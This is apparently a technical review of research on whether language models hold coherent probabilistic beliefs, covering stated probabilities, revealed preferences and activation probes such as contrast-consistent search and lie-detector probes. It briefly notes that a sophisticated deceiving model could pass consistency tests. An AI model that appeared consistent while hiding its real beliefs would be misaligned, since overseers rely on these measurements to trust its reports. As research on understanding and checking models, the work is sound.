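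The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. The average difference was 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.293 for its token probabilities. Variation between identical requests would account for only about 0.013 of Jev's difference. Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities more often favored "yes" for both (47 pairs) than "no" for both (10 pairs). A coherence score therefore depends on how we read the probabilities as well as on the model.

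Jev looked less coherent with three labels than on negation. When Li and colleagues asked about the labels one at a time, its three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, when they should sum to 1. Sensitivity to wording may explain some of its violations. The study has no paraphrase test like Potash's, but Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event here, differed by 0.06 on average.

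Matta and colleagues tested whether calibration could substitute for coherence. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.4. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences in three rival answers to the same question sum to 1.2. Matta and colleagues found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the axioms unchanged.

They also compared how well confidence estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The share of repeated answers that agreed was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. For stated confidence, the figure was 56%. So stated confidence was the less informative estimate, and it had nearly satisfied the product rule only because it was almost always close to 1.

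### Comparing GPT-5 with people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) includes a human baseline, which the other recent studies lack. Before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 people estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person of a given age, gender, education and home state who didn't know the result.

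The probabilities people gave for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state had a sum that differed from 1 by an average of 0.248, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated a conjunction as more probable than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. When people made this mistake, they often rated the conjunction above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

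However, Imannezhad and colleagues showed GPT-5 its seven most recent answers with each question, to imitate human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 estimated Trump's chance of winning Ohio after estimating Biden's, it always had the earlier answer. Its near-perfect total is therefore weak evidence that its answers would agree if it gave them in separate conversations. The result for conjunctions is more informative, because GPT-5 was soon no longer shown its answers about single states. The comparison with people is also uneven, since people could not look back at an exact record of their answers.

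### Incoherence as a sign of error

If a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the right probability of rain is. Incoherence would be more useful if we could also use it to identify which models or answers to distrust.

Across models, the relationship between coherence and accuracy depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues compared the size of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.92 for violations of the product rule and 0.60 for violations of the complement rule. On questions from news articles, the correlation for the complement rule was −0.36, so forecasters with larger violations tended to be slightly more accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news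 questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they note that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relationship among 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 logically related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They then computed the largest sure loss per dollar staked, which ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, compared with 0.05 for the rain agent. Models with larger sure losses tended to have worse Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

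The accuracy differences were small, though, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Part of the relationship between sure loss and accuracy is also guaranteed. With a sure loss of 0.2, making the 14 probabilities coherent requires changing at least one of them by 0.2 or more. By de Finetti's result on squared distance, replacing them with the nearest coherent set would lower the total Brier score by at least 0.04, or about 0.003 per event, whatever the outcomes. The sure loss was also sensitive to the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding irrelevant details could raise it tenfold.

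In each of the seven models Potash tested, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT. The average error for items with residuals above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times the average for items with residuals of at most 0.1.

Part of this relationship is arithmetical. The residual is the difference between the direct answer and the decomposition, so it can't be larger than their two errors combined:

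|r| ≤ |error of direct answer| + |error of decomposition|,

with everything in log-odds. If the residual is 0.6, at least one of the errors must be 0.3 or more. The direct answer's error is thus one ingredient of the residual, and the two would be correlated even if incoherence told us nothing else about which items are hard. For example, if the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the rank correlation between the sizes of the residual and the direct error would be about 0.37. Real errors need not behave this way, so 0.37 is only a rough guide. But it shows that correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are weaker evidence of a further connection than they seem.

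An arithmetical relationship can still be useful, because we can compute the residual without knowing the truth. A large one guarantees a large error somewhere, but it doesn't tell us where. When Gemini's residual exceeded 0.5, its decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku this happened only 28% of the time, so the direct answer was usually better. And a small residual guarantees nothing, since both answers can be wrong in the same way. GPT's direct answers were off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its mean residual. (Some of that error comes from items that use words such as "usually", where the correct answer depends on hidden numbers.)

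If incoherence caused much of a model's error, making its forecasts coherent should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by treating GPT-4o mini's forecasts as market prices and replacing them with the prices a trader would move them to. The new forecasts were more coherent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more accurate.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) studies a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its forecasts still violated the complement rule, and it sometimes gave one event a higher probability than a second event that the first entailed. Adjusting each group of related forecasts to make them coherent removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster, without enforcing coherence, improved it by 6.6%.

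The small gain from coherence is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which concerns the total score over all the related propositions, not the score on each one. If the rain agent lowers its credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.55 and its credence in no rain from 0.5 to 0.45, and it rains, its total score improves, but a test that scores only the forecast of rain will show a loss. The forecast of rain gets worse, while the forecast of no rain improves by more.

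Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement, 9.3%, by training a second model to revise each group of forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. When they left out the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts.

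## Inferring a model's beliefs from its choices

A model could pass every test of its stated probabilities by writing coherent numbers that are unrelated to its decisions. An alternative, following Ramsey and Savage, is to infer its credences from its choices. Language models are in one way ideal subjects for this, because an experimenter can offer a model thousands of imaginary choices, each in a new conversation. But choices depend on values as well as beliefs.

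### Testing a finite set of choices

Savage's axioms describe preferences among all possible acts, and nobody can ask about all of them. A few answers can violate some of the axioms, such as transitivity, but no finite set of answers can violate the small-event postulate. The postulate requires only that some division of the states be fine enough, and a finer division than those tried might still work. A set of answers can also violate none of the axioms and still fit no probability function, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's ordering of events shows.

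Andrews proposes testing models with a theorem about finite data that Echenique and Saito (2015) proved in *Savage in the Market*. In each round, an agent spends a budget of tokens on claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. The theorem gives a condition that the purchases satisfy if and only if there is a single probability function and a single concave utility function for money under which every purchase has the highest expected utility the agent could afford. Concave means that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before.

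Suppose an agent makes these purchases:

| Round | Tokens per $1 if it rains | Tokens per $1 if it stays dry | Agent's payout if it rains | Agent's payout if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 | $4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $8 | $7 |

In round 1, the agent could have had two more cents in the rain for each cent it gave up in dry weather. It had less money in the rain, so an extra cent there was worth at least as much to it. Since it didn't make this trade, it must consider dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, and therefore have a credence of at least ⅔ in dry weather. By the same reasoning, round 2 implies a credence of at least ⅔ in rain, but no probability function allows both because they add up to more than 1.

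A weaker test, which checks only whether some utility function over pairs of payouts fits the purchases, would not detect this. The two choices don't directly conflict, because the agent's second purchase would have cost 22 tokens in round 1, when the agent had only 11. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 came very close to passing the weaker test in 2023.

To get the general condition, let μ(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let u′(x) be the value of an extra dollar when it already has x. If λ is the value of an extra token in that round, the agent should buy claims on s until

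μ(s) × u′(x) = λ × price.

We pair larger payouts with smaller ones so that every state and every round appears as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones. For each pair, we divide the price of the claim with the larger payout by the price of the other. When we multiply these ratios, the credences and the λs cancel, leaving only ratios of u′. None of these exceeds 1, because u′ never rises as the payout grows, so the product can't exceed 1. In the example, pairing $4 with $3 and $8 with $7 gives 2/1 × 2/1 = 4. Echenique and Saito proved that if no such product exceeds 1, one probability function and one utility function fit all the purchases. A linear program can check this condition.

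Andrews measures the size of a violation by ignoring comparisons between nearly equal payouts. Here the conflict disappears once we ignore pairs in which the smaller payout is at least ⅞ of the larger, so the penalty is 1 − ⅞ = 0.125.

An agent can fail this test without having inconsistent beliefs. It may like risk, which Echenique and Saito rule out by assuming concave utility, or it may value money more in some states than in others. An agent with incoherent credences can also pass the test, just as it can satisfy Savage's axioms.

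Echenique, Imai and Saito report in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most of their subjects failed this test, making choices that fit some utility function but not subjective expected utility. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had tried the test on a language model.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

Without the joint test, we have to look at preferences and beliefs separately. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility m and a variance v, and fitted these to the choices with the formula

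P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(v_x + v_y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

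Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the same outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose A less often as A improves. Across 16 model configurations, this held in only 59.5% of comparisons on average. The figure ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised it by 17 to 33 percentage points, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one.

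When the language models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. A simple statistical model, given the version and the rival outcome, predicted choices it was not fitted to with an average score of 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

This test is strict, because even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. If a model chose at random with chances of 50% for one version and 55% for the next, 20 trials of each would show a fall about a third of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most randomness, and most rates were close to 0 or 1, so the reversals are probably real. The two studies are compatible, because a utility function can describe most of a model's choices while small reversals remain common. A good approximate fit is not enough for Ramsey and Savage, though,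 since even one such reversal makes preferences intransitive.

Results on moral choices are similarly mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of vignettes each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices. No model had a consistent ranking in all 12 sets, though GPT-5.2 did in ten.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for choices among lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. To test continuity, they offered models a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5%. A model passed if it switched options only once. Models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often. But the prompts for continuity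 and independence told the model to maximize its money, so it could pass by doing arithmetic. The lotteries also came with every probability stated, so these tests reveal little about the model's own credences.

In one of their examples, a small Qwen3 model was offered $20 or $30. It reasoned that it should answer "indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then chose the $30, so it is unclear what stake, if any, the model had in the choice.

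Tak and colleagues also found that a Qwen3 model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with an unknown chance. This could mean that its credence in winning the second bet was below ½. The preference would conflict with having a single probability only if, as in Ellsberg's example, the model also preferred the known 50% chance to a bet on the opposite outcome.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

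Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, can predict many different answers the model gives about the same event. They don't require the model to follow any axiom exactly.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify secret werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

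For each case, the model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked it to choose a verbal rating or a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard up to the model, and the other 12 described four decision problems in three ways each. For example, these instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected value:

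- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

Let z be the hidden number for a case. For each decision prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log-odds of choosing to act = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z,

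with β_j positive, so that a higher z always makes acting more likely. The model is as likely to act as not when the log-odds of z equal −α_j/β_j. Suppose this threshold is at z = 0.2 and β_j is 2. The model will then act about 94% of the time if z is 0.5, and about 16% of the time if z is 0.1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, which ties the hidden number to the ordinary scale of probability.

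They estimated α_j, β_j and the other parameters from one group of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

For the strongest of the nine models tested, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and performance generally rose with capability. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not improve the predictions.

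The restriction to simple, increasing curves is important because a single real number can encode any list of answers with a complicated enough decoding rule. Wilder similarly argues in a blog post about the wider project that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behavior. Attributing beliefs is therefore informative only if we first say how beliefs ought to affect actions.

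A harder test is to predict answers to a type of question not used in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for every framing and replaced the log-odds of z with their distance from the log-odds of the instructed threshold. They fitted the parameters to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted answers in the third. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

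### Effects of framing and reasoning

The three framings should lead to the same decisions. Ramsey thought it absurd for choices to depend on how we present the options, but weaker models' choices often did. These models often needed a higher z to act when acting meant accepting a bet. Such a model might state a probability of 0.6 for rain and still refuse a bet that gains 2 points if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, although any credence above ⅓ makes this bet favorable. These framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds were plotted.

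Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief but don't necessarily represent them as probabilities. This fits the finding that these models' answers under every framing rise with the same hidden number. Smolin and Wilder also note that a model may avoid bets because it is risk-averse, in which case the framing affects its values and not its beliefs.

The hidden number can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Other answers given after the same line of reasoning also usually predicted an answer better than answers given after a different line did.

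If a model reasons before each answer, it may reach different conclusions in two conversations. Its probabilities may then conflict across the conversations, even if they are coherent within each one. This affects whether we should attribute the credences we measure to the model as a whole or only to the model in a particular conversation.

### Decisions that reflect more than the stated probability

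For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the available answers together. But that probability may still leave out something the model uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and four medical problems. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or declined to decide.

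Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill. If that number reflects everything the model has inferred about their health, the patients it diagnoses as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model's decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. This test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms.

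The stated probabilities failed the test in all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, though often by a small amount. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability to predict illness reduced the squared error by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, with wide margins of error, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the problem.

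Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices shifted consistently toward the actions that make more sense when illness is likely. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests behaves as some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs would. This doesn't show that the agent has those beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

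Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on their hidden number and found only small failures in the most capable models. Their finding doesn't contradict the earlier result, because their number is based on all 16 answers and the strongest models they tested are newer.

A follow-up by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used stated probabilities to work out the models' values. If a model diagnoses illness whenever its stated probability is at least 0.25, it gives a missed illness three times the weight of a false alarm, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The weights inferred this way matched 61 to 82% of each model's decisions, while the weights the models reported matched 24 to 60%.

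The researchers then added the model's own stated probability, taken from a separate conversation, to the decision prompt. This gave the model no new evidence about the patient, but the model became more willing to make a diagnosis, and the values implied by its choices changed substantially. Ramsey worried that offering someone a bet might change their beliefs. Here, mentioning a probability changed what the models seemed to value, so an experimenter can't assume that a model's values stay fixed when its information changes.

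### One proposition or many

All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts about a case concern the same event, so even perfect predictions from one hidden number would not establish that the model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model answers every question about whether it will rain as if z were 0.6, and every question about whether it will stay dry as if z were 0.5. Each set of answers would pass the test, but the two probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

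Coherence depends on how a model's credences in different propositions relate to each other, while predictability requires only that the model treat each proposition the same way from one question to the next.

In their first study, Yamin and colleagues tested models' decisions and also used the law of total probability to check each model's probability of illness against its probabilities of illness given different values of another fact about the patient. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

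Smolin and Wilder's method could be extended to test coherence. An experimenter could infer one hidden number from a model's decisions about rain and another from its decisions about dry weather, then check whether they sum to 1. The decisions would have to include thresholds or bets with known payoffs. Otherwise, only the model's stated probabilities would set the scale of the hidden numbers.

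## Looking for coherent belief in internal activations

A model states probabilities and makes choices in text, so both reflect how it writes as well as what it represents. A probe avoids this problem by estimating confidence in a sentence directly from the model's activations. But a probe is also a trained model, so its estimates depend on its training objective.

### How a probe produces a number

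The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get a score s. It then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and a constant of 0. If the vector for "it will rain" is (2, −1), then s = 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, and the reading is about 0.6. If the vector for "it will not rain" is (1.2, −1), then s = 0 and the reading is 0.5. These are the rain agent's credences. The probe computes each reading separately, so the two don't have to sum to 1.

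Researchers can choose the weights in two main ways. They can collect sentences they know to be true or false, and adjust the weights until the readings are close to 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones. Or they can use sentences without labels and adjust the weights until the readings for related sentences are consistent with each other. The second way might work even for questions nobody can answer.

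Neither method rewards a probe for matching the model's own confidence. Suppose a model internally represents 90% confidence in each of 100 similar statements, of which 70 are true. A probe trained on truth labels would do best to output 0.7 for each statement. Its outputs would be well calibrated but would hide the model's overconfidence.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best-known attempt to train a probe on coherence alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a representation of truth must be consistent under negation, and that few other features in a model would be.

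They first answered each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for each version. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To hide the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. They then trained a linear probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

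loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²,

where p⁺ is the reading for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the reading for the "No" version. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the readings sum to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is there because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by reading 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
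|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The rain agent's numbers have the highest loss here, but the loss does not measure coherence, since the incoherent pair 0.4 and 0.4 has a slightly lower loss than the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45. The loss also pushes every reading toward 0 or 1, however unsure the model may be. A CCS probe could therefore at best show which statements a model accepts, not its credences.

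After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For readings of 0.6 and 0.5 this is 0.55, the same value the nearest coherent credences give to rain. An answer above 0.5 could mean either "yes" or "no", because swapping the two readings doesn't change the loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe could never score below 50%.

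Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets. On the five models that had not trained on most of the data, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted to give each answer equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. They also tried putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still 83.8% accurate. The result suggested that the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong.

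### What else changes with the answer

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that many features other than truth respect negation, whereas the argument for CCS depends on there being few. For any feature that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the letter k, a probe can output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the outputs have nothing to do with truth.

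The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A linear probe can detect only features that are easy to separate in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly using the language model Chinchilla and a set of positive and negative movie reviews.

The first experiment added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many training runs, the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

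The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. (They may not have represented her opinion as such. Checking whether her word matched the proposed answer would have given the same readings.)

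In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic, and giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her view of the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Coherence may not explain why CCS works when it does. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a method that ignores coherence and finds the direction in which the paired activations vary most. The two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. An earlier analysis of Burns and colleagues' results found the simpler method about 97% as effective as CCS. So most of CCS's success seems to come from pairing the statements and removing the difference in wording. As *Cluster-norm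 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, CCS then assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, and it may not be.

One could require more coherence by adding the conjunction bound or the law of total probability to the loss. That would probably exclude features such as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude a feature that represents Alice's opinion. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict text from many writers, and a person's beliefs can satisfy all of these rules.

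### Labelled probes and the word "not"

Labels seem to avoid the problem, since they let us check whether a probe tracks truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added statements about capitals. They trained each probe on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. On the six original topics, accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%.

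But the datasets contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann rewrote some of the statements, turning "the earth orbits the sun" into "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The ranges below cover three layers near the end of the network.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
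|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, with none in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, with the original statements and negations from the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. Actual accuracy was around 40%, which suggests that "not" affected the readings, but too little. Even in the last row, where the probes had trained on the original version of every test statement and hundreds of other negations, they did only slightly better than guessing.

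Coherence can be used to find errors in a probe without any labels. For example, a probe that ignored "not" might assign 0.9 to both "the earth orbits the sun" and its negation. These add up to 1.8, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1.

More varied training data can fix this error, but Herrmann and Levinstein see a wider problem. We can label only claims that are settled and unambiguous, and among those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth will pass every test we can build from labeled claims, but may fail on the open questions we wanted it for.

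### What later probes changed

Later researchers put negations into the training data and looked for truth in other layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a classifier that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, to distinguish unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. Linear classifiers separated true from false statements best in that model's early to middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only the last eight or so of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, which may be one reason their probes did badly.

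A flexible enough probe could learn to answer the questions itself instead of reading an answer from the activations. To check for this, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares ordinary probes with probes trained on random labels. On multiple-choice questions given to DeepSeek-R1, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to was right 88% of the time, while the same kind of probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time. A linear probe reading the same layer was right only 32% of the time. So inaccurate or incoherent probe outputs may be due to the probe rather than the model's representation.

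A probe's reading for a sentence can also depend on context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found places in the network where the reading behaves as if it were conditional on related sentences before it. This is reasonable if the earlier sentences are evidence, but it means that each reading applies to a sentence in a particular context.

### Testing all four criteria

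*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) applies all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like representation. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the *residual stream* (the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to) and on the outputs of single *attention heads* (the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens).

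Their verdicts on the criteria were:

- *Accuracy.* Large models showed strong sensitivity to truth.
- *Use.* Pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's later behavior.
- *Coherence.* Calibrated probes, tested within and across datasets, gave moderately coherent readings.
- *Uniformity.* Probes trained on diverse data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects.

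The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found earlier that the direction of truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity. But a probe trained on many subjects at once can look for a direction that works for all of them, and one seems to exist. The model might still use a different direction for each subject, so the result is stronger if the shared direction is also the one that changes the model's behavior.

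The readings were less coherent than accurate. A representation can separate most truths from most falsehoods and still assign the wrong degree of confidence to many of them, and only these errors in confidence need affect whether the readings are coherent.

### How close the readings come to coherence

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how large such errors are. They probed 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, and about half of them were negated.

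Dies and colleagues trained probes with three outputs, for "true", "false" and "neither", which always sum to 1. To train the third, they used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which a model should neither accept nor reject. The probes read the vectors for all of a statement's tokens, not just the last. They used separate data to calibrate the outputs and choose the best layer.

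A second set of probes read conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are two statements from the same subject. If x is false, the conditional counts as neither true nor false. Otherwise, it is true, false or neither according to whether P is. There are nine ways to combine the values of x and P, so the readings are coherent if some probability function on these nine cases agrees with all of them. Write T, F and N for the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither". Dies and colleagues prove that the readings are coherent exactly when four conditions hold:

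- T(given x, P) ≤ T(P), because the conditional can be true only if P is.
- F(given x, P) ≤ F(P), because the conditional can be false only if P is.
- F(x) ≤ N(given x, P), because the conditional is neither whenever x is false.
- N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x), because the conditional is neither only if P is neither or x is false.

For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four conditions. This low rate means little, because a reading of 0.002 counts as a failure where the limit is 0.001. The distance to the nearest coherent readings is more informative. Dies and colleagues measured this distance as the root-mean-square change over the nine numbers, three each for P, x and the conditional. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

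They call these adjustments modest, but averaging over nine numbers makes a violation look smaller. Suppose the probes give these readings:

| Statement | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Given x, P | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The conditional's probability of being true exceeds P's by 0.10, which violates the first condition. The smallest repair changes both to 0.85, offsets each change equally across "false" and "neither", and leaves the readings for x unchanged. The root-mean-square change over all nine numbers is only 0.029. By the same calculation, a distance of 0.052 is compatible with violating this condition by up to 0.18. That is larger than the rain agent's excess of 0.1, so the readings for medicines and words are only roughly coherent.

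The probes' training may also explain some of the coherence. The labels for the conditional probes came from the same truth table that defines coherence here, and the truth values of real statements are always consistent with each other. If both sets of probes were perfectly accurate, their readings would therefore be perfectly coherent, whatever else the model was doing. This could be why the distances are smallest for cities, where the facts are most clear-cut. The type of probe also affected coherence, since a simpler probe, which measures how far a vector lies between the average of one class and the average of the rest, gave less coherent readings.

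The four conditions never compare P with "not P", so they don't test the complement rule. They would not detect a probe that gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain.

### Stable and fragile beliefs

Dies and colleagues wanted these probabilities to measure what they call *graded belief stability*. They count a statement as believed if its "true" reading is higher than its other readings. The stability of a belief P is the share of statements x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which the reading for "given x, P" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest "true" reading of any believed statement.

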